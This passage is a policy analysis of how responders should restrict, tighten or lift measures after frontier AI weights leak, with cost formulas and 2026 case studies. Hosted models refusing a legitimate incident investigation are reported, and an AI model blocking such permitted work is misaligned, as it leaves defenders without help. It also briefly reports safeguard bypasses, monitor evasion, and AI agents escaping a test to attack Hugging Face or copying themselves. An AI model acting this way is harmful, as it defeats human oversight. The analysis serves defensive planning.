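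The arithmetic also applies only if the danger comes from wide availability. If a single capable holder could cause the catastrophe and already has the weights, restricting everyone else hardly changes the risk. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cautions developers to weigh the benefits of their work against the possibility of a "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes devastation so easy to cause that it can't be prevented. Once the weights have been stolen, it is too late for developers to apply this advice to them.

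Most dangerous capabilities probably fall between software flaws and pathogens with no cure, and defending against them requires some measures that take weeks and others that take years. Responders who expect a six-month delay should spend it on measures they can finish in that time, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and disconnecting machines that nobody can patch. Governments have to start slower measures, such as speeding up vaccine production, before any leak.

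## What restrictions cost and which neighbours to restrict

Restrictions that delay the spread of leaked weights give defenders time for repairs, but much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the leak. Whether the delay is worth that burden depends a good deal on whom responders restrict.

### Who pays, and for how long

The best-recorded sudden restriction on a frontier model followed a deliberate release, not a leak. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government's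 letter contained no specific details of its concern.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Until then, the burden was uneven. Outlook Business reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited but could not get access.

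The order probably caused little delay. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and a much weaker model of its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the government may have had other, unpublished worries. But if the finding is right, anyone shut out of Fable 5 could have done the same task with another model.

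Some of the disruption continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Restrictions after a leak would have similar costs and some others. The table separates one-time costs from those that continue while a restriction is in place, and shows which costs end when it is lifted.

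| Cost | Who bears it | One-off or running | After the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost access to models, websites or machines | Lawful users | Running | Mostly ends |
| Checks on customers and their work | Cloud companies, hosts and their customers | Both | Mostly ends |
| Halted research | Laboratories and universities | Running | Work resumes, but some staff and results are gone |
| Lost trade | Exporters and their customers | Running | Some customers stay with new suppliers |
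| Lost trust | Developers and allied governments | One-off | Recovers slowly |
| Publicity for the leak | Anyone the model could harm | One-off | Permanent |
| Users moving to places monitors can't see | Everyone who relies on the monitoring | Running | Often lasts |

Some burdens of restrictions are easy to overlook because no one is billed for them. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories after the Claude Code leak, and developers lost working time even though Anthropic quickly withdrew most of its request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of AI users. A company that builds such controls has to maintain them even if no second order comes.

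Publicity can undo a restriction completely. Suppose there are 100 copies, doubling every 60 days, and responders remove 90 of them. This would normally delay the spread by about 200 days. But if news of the crackdown attracts more people, and copies start to double every 45 days, there will be 100,000 copies after about 20 months, the same number as without the crackdown. After that, there will be more.

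Commey also separates running costs from one-time losses. The baseline model assigns a permanent loss only to publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them. But Commey acknowledges that central control can bring one-time losses too, for instance if intruders compromise the provider, a government captures it for political ends, or many services that depend on it fail together. Users also have to show the provider their prompts. These harms grow if responders to a leak push everyone towards a few supervised services.

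The total cost of a restriction is then

c = set-up cost + monthly cost × months + lasting losses

A restriction that costs $0.8 million to set up and $0.2 million a month to run will cost $2 million over six months and $5.6 million over two years, not counting any lasting losses.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Restrictions can also hinder people who are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an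 attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Nobody seems to have established whether the classifier that Anthropic added after the June order played a part.

The staff then ran GLM 5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data, and the credentials in it, also never left the company.

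The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI had removed the attacking models' guardrails for the test they escaped from, so they had no such trouble. For a few days, the defender could not get clear answers from a restricted model while the attacker had an unrestricted frontier model.

This is good evidence that some defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, and need it before an attack begins. If the US government had made GLM 5.2 hard to download, Hugging Face would have had to investigate more slowly or persuade a provider to lift its safeguards during an emergency. Defenders could face the same problem after a leak if hosting sites and cloud companies, wary of stolen weights, refused any large model of uncertain origin.

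The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence against restricting leaked weights. Z.ai had published GLM 5.2 openly, so a restriction confined to a stolen file would not have affected it. Hugging Face also reported only one incident, and it has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them. Even so, it says the incident is no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it recommends that defenders have a vetted model ready.

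Providers could also address part of the problem by approving incident responders in advance and giving them a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic already does with Mythos 5. Investigators would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company, which some won't want to do. Commey recommends measuring how much safeguards deter misuse separately from how much they obstruct legitimate work. For hosted models, the Hugging Face case is evidence only about the obstruction.

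### The dispute over open weights

A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, dozens of companies published a joint letter defending open models. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, which many American companies use. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

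The signatories argue that open models let a start-up or university build on advanced AI without training its own, keep prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control weights after release and altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and relying on a few creates single points of failure.

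Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, but Amodei denied that it had ever advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Anthropic instead wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei accepts that such tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

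So neither side wants a blanket ban, and they agree about competition and customers' control. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and is most worried about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while a defence takes years. The Center for AI Safety goes further and holds that the balance generally favours attackers. The signatories' case is stronger for software, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, although repairs have often been slow. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable.

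The argument for openness is weaker for leaked weights. A university can't lawfully build on a stolen model, and most researchers who might have inspected it will stay away. The signatories accept targeted legal measures against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. But Amodei's argument about legitimate businesses applies to leaks too. Law-abiding companies mostly won't touch stolen weights anyway, so restricting these companies will burden them heavily and delay few attackers, unless an attacker could get a copy through them.

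### A rule for choosing neighbours

Responders could restrict any neighbour of a known holder, for example by suspending a company's access to shared systems or requiring licences for a country's data centres. Let p be the chance that a copy reaches a given neighbour, and q the chance that the restriction then stops it from spreading further. If stopping it there buys a delay worth V, the restriction gains p × q × V on average. It is worth imposing when

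p × q × V > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/(q × V).

Suppose the leaked model would do $100 million of damage a month once it spread, and stopping it at this neighbour would delay the damage by five months. V is then $500 million. With q at 0.4, a restriction that costs $2 million makes sense if p is above 1%, while one that costs $60 million makes sense only if p is above 30%. Responders can therefore justify asking many neighbours to change their passwords and keep their logs, but can justify fully suspending very few.

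The cost of a restriction has to include other people's losses. If a suspension costs the developer $2 million and the neighbour and its customers $58 million, a developer that counts only its own losses will impose it even when p is just over 1%. This is a good reason for someone else to review the decision, or for the developer to compensate neighbours that turn out not to have had a copy.

Passing the test is not enough to justify a restriction if a cheaper measure would provide most of the benefit. The table compares a $2 million package of password changes and logging (q = 0.4) with a $60 million suspension (q = 0.9). It shows the average gain minus the cost, in millions of dollars, with V still at $500 million.

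| Chance that a copy reaches the neighbour | Passwords and logs | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | −15 |
| 20% | 38 | 30 |
| 30% | 58 | 75 |

When p is 20%, the suspension is better than doing nothing, but the cheap package is better still. The suspension is the best of the three only when p is above about 23%, because it costs $58 million more than the cheap package and raises q by only 0.5 more.

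When there are several neighbours, stopping a copy at one of them achieves nothing if the file gets out through another. If s is the chance that it spreads by some other route anyway, the gain falls to p × q × V × (1 − s). With s at 80%, the original $2 million restriction is worthwhile only if p is at least 5%, and the $60 million one can't pay for itself even if the copy is certain to arrive. After breakout, s is close to 1, so restricting particular neighbours is almost always a waste.

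### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026, although outsiders had gained access to a model, not its weights. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to about 40 organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

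*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It also reports that they guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. Raluca Saceanu, a security executive quoted in The Insider, considered it probably a misuse of access rather than a classic hack. The group reportedly built simple websites and launched no attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that they avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. A monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would therefore have missed them.

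The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Bloomberg's source said the group could reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

Anthropic could restrict four kinds of neighbour: the contractor's other staff, other contractors with similar access, the organisations it had invited, and Mercor. Because the weights stayed on machines it supervised, Anthropic could also end the misuse once it detected it, which makes V smaller. Say V is $50 million.

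If there was a 50% chance that outsiders could get back in through another of the contractor's accounts, and suspending the whole environment had a 90% chance of stopping them, the suspension would be worth $22.5 million. Few contractors would cost that much to replace for a few weeks. For an invited organisation with no known link to the group, the chance of outsiders getting in might be 0.5%, which would make suspension worth only $225,000. Mozilla, one such organisation, was using the model to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, so cutting Mozilla off would probably have cost more than that. Moving the model to an address nobody could guess, and checking each user's permission there, would have closed the route for all neighbours at once and cost very little.

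Limiting access also had drawbacks before anyone broke the limits. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, did. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, so a company that had itself been hacked lost business.

It is unclear how the case ended. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April. Later that month, VKTR wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities. Other companies that rely on contractors would have learned more from those answers than from knowing only that the breach happened.

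### When the probability is a guess

There have been too few leaks for responders to measure p the way an insurer measures the risk of fire, so using the rule can make a guess look more rigorous than it is. But anyone deciding whether to restrict a neighbour is already acting on some view of how likely a copy is to arrive there, and writing that view down lets other people challenge it.

A rough estimate of p is often enough. If officials think p is between 2% and 10%, they should impose the $2 million restriction but not the $60 million one, wherever p falls in that range. The gain is proportional to p, so officials who think 1% and 9% are equally likely can use 5%.

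When the decision depends on the estimate, responders can often improve it before they act. Suppose a neighbour's p is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. The average is 30%, at which the $60 million restriction just breaks even. If investigators first find out which figure is right, responders can restrict the neighbour only if p is 55%, when the gain is $110 million and the net benefit is $50 million. The chance of this is 50%, so the investigation is worth up to $25 million, minus any harm from waiting.

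Useful evidence includes shared credentials, large transfers from the holder's machines, a common contractor, and a sudden order for suitable chips. Suppose p starts at 2%, and responders then find a connection to the holder's server that is 20 times as likely if the copy has moved to the neighbour as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, p rises to about 29%, which is well above the level that justifies the cheap restriction and just below the level that justifies the expensive one.

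People can still choose a p that produces the answer they want. This is less likely if the investigators who estimate p don't also decide on the restriction, and if they commit to a figure before learning what it would permit.

### Suspicion and nationality

The more serious worry is that officials will give a neighbour a high p because of where its people come from. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, made a guess of this sort about the Mythos case when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got in, China already had too. He may be right that a capable state would succeed where amateurs did, but that is not evidence about any particular Chinese company, let alone a Chinese engineer in California.

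Nationality is a poor basis for restriction, even if it carries a little information. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a country's nationals working in the industry would receive a copy. With V at $500 million and q at 0.4, restricting one of them gains $20,000 on average, which is less than it costs to take a skilled engineer off a project for a few months. If the same engineer had shared credentials with the known holder, p might be 5% and the gain $10 million, or 500 times as much. That gain would be the same for an engineer of any nationality.

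Suspicion also worsens the other terms of the rule. Responders depend on neighbours to preserve logs and report odd transfers, so q falls if those neighbours feel accused. The cost rises if good researchers leave, or if a friendly government's agency is locked out, as ENISA was.

Jurisdiction is different from nationality. A government may be able to compel a company on its territory to hand over a file, and its courts may refuse to enforce a foreign order. Both facts affect p and q, and they apply to everyone who works there, whatever their nationality. A fair test is to remove names and countries from the evidence, leave in the legal powers that apply, and ask a reviewer whether it would justify the same restriction on a company at home.

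## When to tighten, relax or stop

A restriction that makes sense in the first week of a leak may no longer make sense by the tenth. Responders have to reconsider it each week, usually without knowing whether the weights are still within a closed group or someone has already posted them where monitors haven't looked.

### A rule for each week

Let b now stand for the probability that the weights are still in a closed circle. Let h0 be the chance that such a circle breaks out in a given week without restriction, and h1 the smaller chance with it. A week of restriction lowers the probability of a breakout that week from b × h0 to b × h1. If a breakout would cause a loss L and the restriction costs everyone c per week, it is worth continuing while

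b × (h0 − h1) × L > c

Suppose the weekly risk is 10% without restrictions and 4% with them, the loss L is $1 billion, and the weekly cost of restrictions c is $20 million. A week of restrictions then prevents an expected loss of b × $60 million, so responders should continue while b is above one third. At b = 0.60, a week of restrictions costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of $36 million.

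They can use the same method to decide whether to tighten. If a stricter measure would lower the weekly risk from 4% to 2% for another $15 million, the added benefit would be b × $20 million, so b would have to be above 75% to justify the measure.

This treats each week separately, which suits measures that responders can easily start and stop. If a restriction would be hard to restart, they should keep it until b is somewhat below the threshold.

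### What a quiet week shows

Let d be the chance that monitors notice a breakout in any given week once it has happened. After a week of restriction in which they notice nothing, Bayes' rule gives

new b = b(1 − h1) / [b(1 − h1) + (1 − b(1 − h1)) × (1 − d)]

If b, the chance that the circle is still closed, starts the week at 0.60 and a closed circle has a 4% chance of breaking out that week, the chance that it is still closed at the end is 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.576. The chance that it has broken out is 0.424. If d, the chance of noticing a breakout, is 30%, the chance of an unnoticed breakout is 0.424 × 0.7, or about 0.297, and hearing nothing raises b to 0.576/(0.576 + 0.297) = 0.66. If d is only 5%, b falls to 0.59, because the risk of a new breakout during the week outweighs the slight reassurance from hearing nothing.

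The table continues the calculation, keeping the other numbers fixed.

| Weekly chance of noticing a breakout | b after one quiet week | b after ten | Quiet weeks until b is below one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 15 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 53 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.88 | Never |

Better monitoring can justify a longer restriction. If good monitors find no sign of wider spread, that is good evidence that only a small group has the weights and that the restriction can still help. Good monitors would also detect wider spread after about three weeks on average, compared with twenty weeks when the chance of detection is 5% a week, so responders would waste less money on restrictions that no longer help.

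There may also be no surviving copy, perhaps because police seized the only one. In the earlier hidden-copy calculation, a silent year cut the chance that a copy exists from 50% to 22%. Since b can't exceed that chance, restrictions would then fail the test even if monitors were certain that no breakout had occurred.

### Public downloads and substitutes

Once monitors confirm that the weights are publicly available to download, restrictions meant to confine them to a small group no longer help. Responders should lift most of these restrictions, including contractor suspensions and special checks on neighbours. They can keep takedowns and server closures that still delay casual misusers, but they should justify each one by that delay alone.

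Before lifting any restriction, they should confirm that the file is genuine and that strangers have complete copies. Public evidence was not enough to establish whether the numbat upload was genuine, and a host may have removed the file before anyone finished downloading it. If b was 60% before the upload and there is a 30% chance that a stranger finished downloading the file, b is now 42% (60% × 70%), which still justifies the restriction in the example.

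The loss from a breakout falls as the arrival of an adequate substitute gets closer. Suppose public weights would do $50 million of damage a week until a substitute arrives in 40 weeks. A breakout today would do $2 billion of damage. Preventing it this week saves only part of that, because the copy may still become public later. If that risk stays at 4% a week, preventing a breakout this week delays the damage by about 20 weeks on average, so L is about $1 billion.

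Responders need b to be above 48% with 20 weeks left, when L is about $700 million, and above 80% with 10 weeks left, when L is $420 million. With 7 weeks or fewer left, the restriction isn't worth $20 million a week even if the circle is certainly closed. Responders who start at b = 60% and see nothing should therefore stop after about 11 weeks if they have no monitoring, 19 weeks if d is 5%, and 32 weeks if d is 30%.

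Responders should reduce L only for the kinds of harm that the substitute would make possible. Kimi K3, for example, beat the best American models in one comparison of web design but was well behind them at hacking.

### Lessons from invasive species

People who try to eradicate weeds also have to decide when to stop without being sure what remains. Surveyors miss plants, and seeds can survive in the soil for years. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) criticise the habit of declaring success once the chance that the weed is still there falls to an arbitrary level, such as 5%. They recommend stopping when the expected cost of looking outweighs the expected benefit, and they found that a simple rule of thumb came close to the exact optimum.

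In a simple model of weed eradication, another survey is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the cost of an escape multiplied by the chance that the weed remains and the chance that the survey will find it if it is there. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the weed remains, and an escape would cost as much as 100 surveys. If each survey has a 50% chance of finding a remaining weed, managers should stop after six empty surveys. If each survey has a 25% chance, they should stop after twelve.

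The same trade-off applies to leaks, but finding nothing has different implications. It suggests to a weed manager that the weed is gone and the work can end. When responders are trying to keep weights within a closed group, finding no copies outside it suggests that the weights haven't spread further and the restriction may still be useful. Searching for a last hidden copy is more like the weed problem, except that someone may be hiding the copy deliberately.

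When to stop searching can depend heavily on how researchers model detection. For bitterweed, an invasive plant in Australia, Regan and colleagues calculated that managers should declare eradication after three years of surveys that found no plants. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout and McCarthy, 2008) used the same data and got 11 years. It replaced separate estimates of how easily surveyors find the plant and how long it persists with a formula based on the record of sightings. Nobody has comparable data on leaked frontier weights, so responders should expect at least as much disagreement about when to stop.

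Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, point out that Regan and colleagues' calculation did not include uncertainty about these inputs. They add that the cost of wrongly declaring success is hard to estimate because it includes damage to reputations and to wildlife. Responders would have the same trouble estimating L.

Ramsey and colleagues also warn about declaring success one area at a time. If managers clear ten zones and are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are clear is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The same would be true if ten countries each declared themselves free of a leaked model and their errors were independent. Ramsey and colleagues recommend continuing cheap surveillance, such as reports from the public, in each zone after the expensive work ends. Responders could likewise keep a reporting line open and scan public sites after lifting a restriction.

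Slowing the spread may still be worthwhile when eradication is no longer realistic. Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, modelled this choice and applied the model to the gypsy moth in the United States. As the moth occupies more land, the best strategy changes from eradicating it to slowing it and finally to doing nothing. The strategy changes in the same way if the damage per unit of land falls or people care less about future losses. Slowing the moth can be worthwhile even when only a fairly small area remains free of it, but holding it at a fixed line can be the best strategy only where there is a natural barrier.

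The order of strategies seems right for leaks. Responders can hope to recover every copy from one or two holders, then to slow the spread among a larger group, and after breakout they should mostly stop. Substitutes for the leaked model make containment less worthwhile, as a fall in damage per unit of land does with moths. But moths mostly spread outwards from land they already occupy, while one upload can reach every country on the same day. Responders may therefore have to go from slowing the spread to giving up within hours. The nearest thing to a natural barrier is a shortage of suitable chips, and compression weakens it by letting models run on less hardware.

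### Acting at once or waiting for evidence

Responders may not know at first whether a reported leak is real. Suppose the developer needs a week to find out. During that week, responders can impose the full restriction, wait, or choose the earlier $2 million package of password changes and logging, which in this example cuts the weekly risk of breakout from 10% to 7%. The table shows the average cost of each choice for the week in millions of dollars, including the expected loss from a breakout, with L still at $1 billion.

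| Response | False alarm | True leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Cheap package | 2 | 72 |
| Full restriction | 20 | 60 |

The lighter package is better than waiting if the chance that the report is true is above about 7%. The full restriction is better than the lighter package only above 60%. Responders who considered only waiting and the full restriction would switch to the full restriction at one third, so they would use it on many doubtful reports for which the lighter package is better.

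Waiting is more attractive when a report can be checked quickly, because starting a restriction often has its own cost. If starting the restriction costs $10 million and the developer can check the report in a day, imposing the full restriction immediately is better than waiting only if the report is at least 70% likely to be true.

A strict response to a doubtful alarm can do harm. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 left users without the model for almost three weeks over an ability that, by Anthropic's account, other models already had. Waiting is also dangerous. The leaked Llama weights spread so quickly that a week of investigation would have used up whatever time there was to contain them. The 10% weekly risk is far too low for a holder who wants to publish the weights. If that holder has a 10% chance of uploading them each day, the chance of a breakout within a week is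 52%.

OpenAI acts before confirming a problem when the action is easy to undo. Under procedures it announced in August 2026, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A short pause in training mostly affects the company itself, so it can tolerate many false alarms. A government can't tolerate many if each one cuts off thousands of outside customers, so it should demand stronger evidence or start with the less burdensome package of measures.

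### Deciding before the leak

Officials can rarely estimate b, h0, h1, L and c within hours of a leak, but they don't have to estimate all of them then. A developer can estimate L for each model before releasing it, and cloud companies can estimate what a restriction would cost their customers. Officials can also work out in advance how different estimates would change the threshold. In the example, halving L raises it from one third to two thirds, and doubling L lowers it to one sixth. After a leak, they mainly have to judge b, and a rough estimate is often enough, as it is when they choose which neighbours to restrict.

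Those containing a leak also need to agree in advance on what to do. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action. They favour if-then commitments, which fix who will act and how without predicting when.

Developers already make such commitments for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Meta, for example, commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company can't reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening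 the company's safeguards, one of which is early evidence that its model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking that the company had already set.

These policies are much weaker on what happens after a theft. Eleven of the 12 cover the security of weights, but METR's list of nine common elements does not include a plan for weights that have already leaked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises xAI's statement on preventing theft for describing existing security rather than what xAI will do once a model crosses a risk threshold.

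A leak should trigger a response before anyone gets hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that any theft of weights be reported immediately to international responders, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. They base this on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They consider such early triggers justified when the time to act is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the resulting harm. A leak of a dangerous model meets all three conditions, but a leak of an outdated one probably doesn't meet the second. None of the ten incidents they used to test their framework was a theft of weights, so this trigger remains largely untested. It calls for notifying people, which is far less burdensome than restricting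 them.

A plan for a dangerous model could combine triggers with expiry dates, as in this illustration.

| Trigger | Agreed response | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Credible report of a leak | Developer checks it, and close neighbours change passwords and keep logs | 1 week |
| Confirmed leak, no public download | Full restriction | 4 weeks |
| Strangers have complete copies | Lift everything except useful takedowns and server closures, and pay for repairs | 4 weeks |
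| Adequate substitute available | Lift what remains | No new measures |

Expiry dates are useful because officials have reasons to keep restrictions for too long. People will blame an official who lifts a restriction a week before a breakout, but the thousands of users burdened by another unnecessary week may never complain. Pest managers seem to err in the same direction. Regan and colleagues judged that the bitterweed programme ran longer than necessary. *To sample or eradicate* (2008) found that two US states set insect traps far more densely than its model recommended, perhaps because managers were averse to risk. If a restriction ends by default, anyone who wants to renew it has to justify doing so with a current estimate of b.

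Someone holding a leaked copy can wait out a restriction if they know when it ends, so officials should be free to renew it and should avoid revealing how they will decide. They can also set conditions for ending it sooner. OpenAI kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In a scenario described by O'Brien and colleagues, a developer responds to misuse by limiting how many prompts users can send per hour, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards. Relying on a condition alone is risky after a leak, because a restriction that lasts until every copy is found might never end.

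Companies review their plans too rarely for those reviews to serve as expiry dates for restrictions. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews its framework, which refers to an incident response plan, at least every 12 months. That may be often enough for a plan, but a restriction costing $20 million a week would cost more than $1 billion in that time.

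Some governments could adapt an existing emergency-response system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a Chinese law that divides emergencies into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. China has used these phases for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, and a national standards committee, TC260, has adopted them for AI. Officials would still need to decide what evidence justifies moving a leak from one phase to the next.

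Rehearsals can show whether the people named in a plan can carry it out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* suggests revising the plan after each drill to fix the problems it exposes. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented machines, then asking who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. In their pilot study, some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 government abilities they rated, with no substitute for any of them. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the exact numbers mean little, but a single missing ability could plausibly defeat a response.

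Drills can also improve the estimates in the rule. Responders can use the harmless test files suggested earlier to estimate d. They can estimate h1 by asking hosts and cloud companies to block a practice transfer. If they can't reach a foreign cloud company on a Sunday, h1 is closer to h0 than the plan assumes, and the restriction is less useful.
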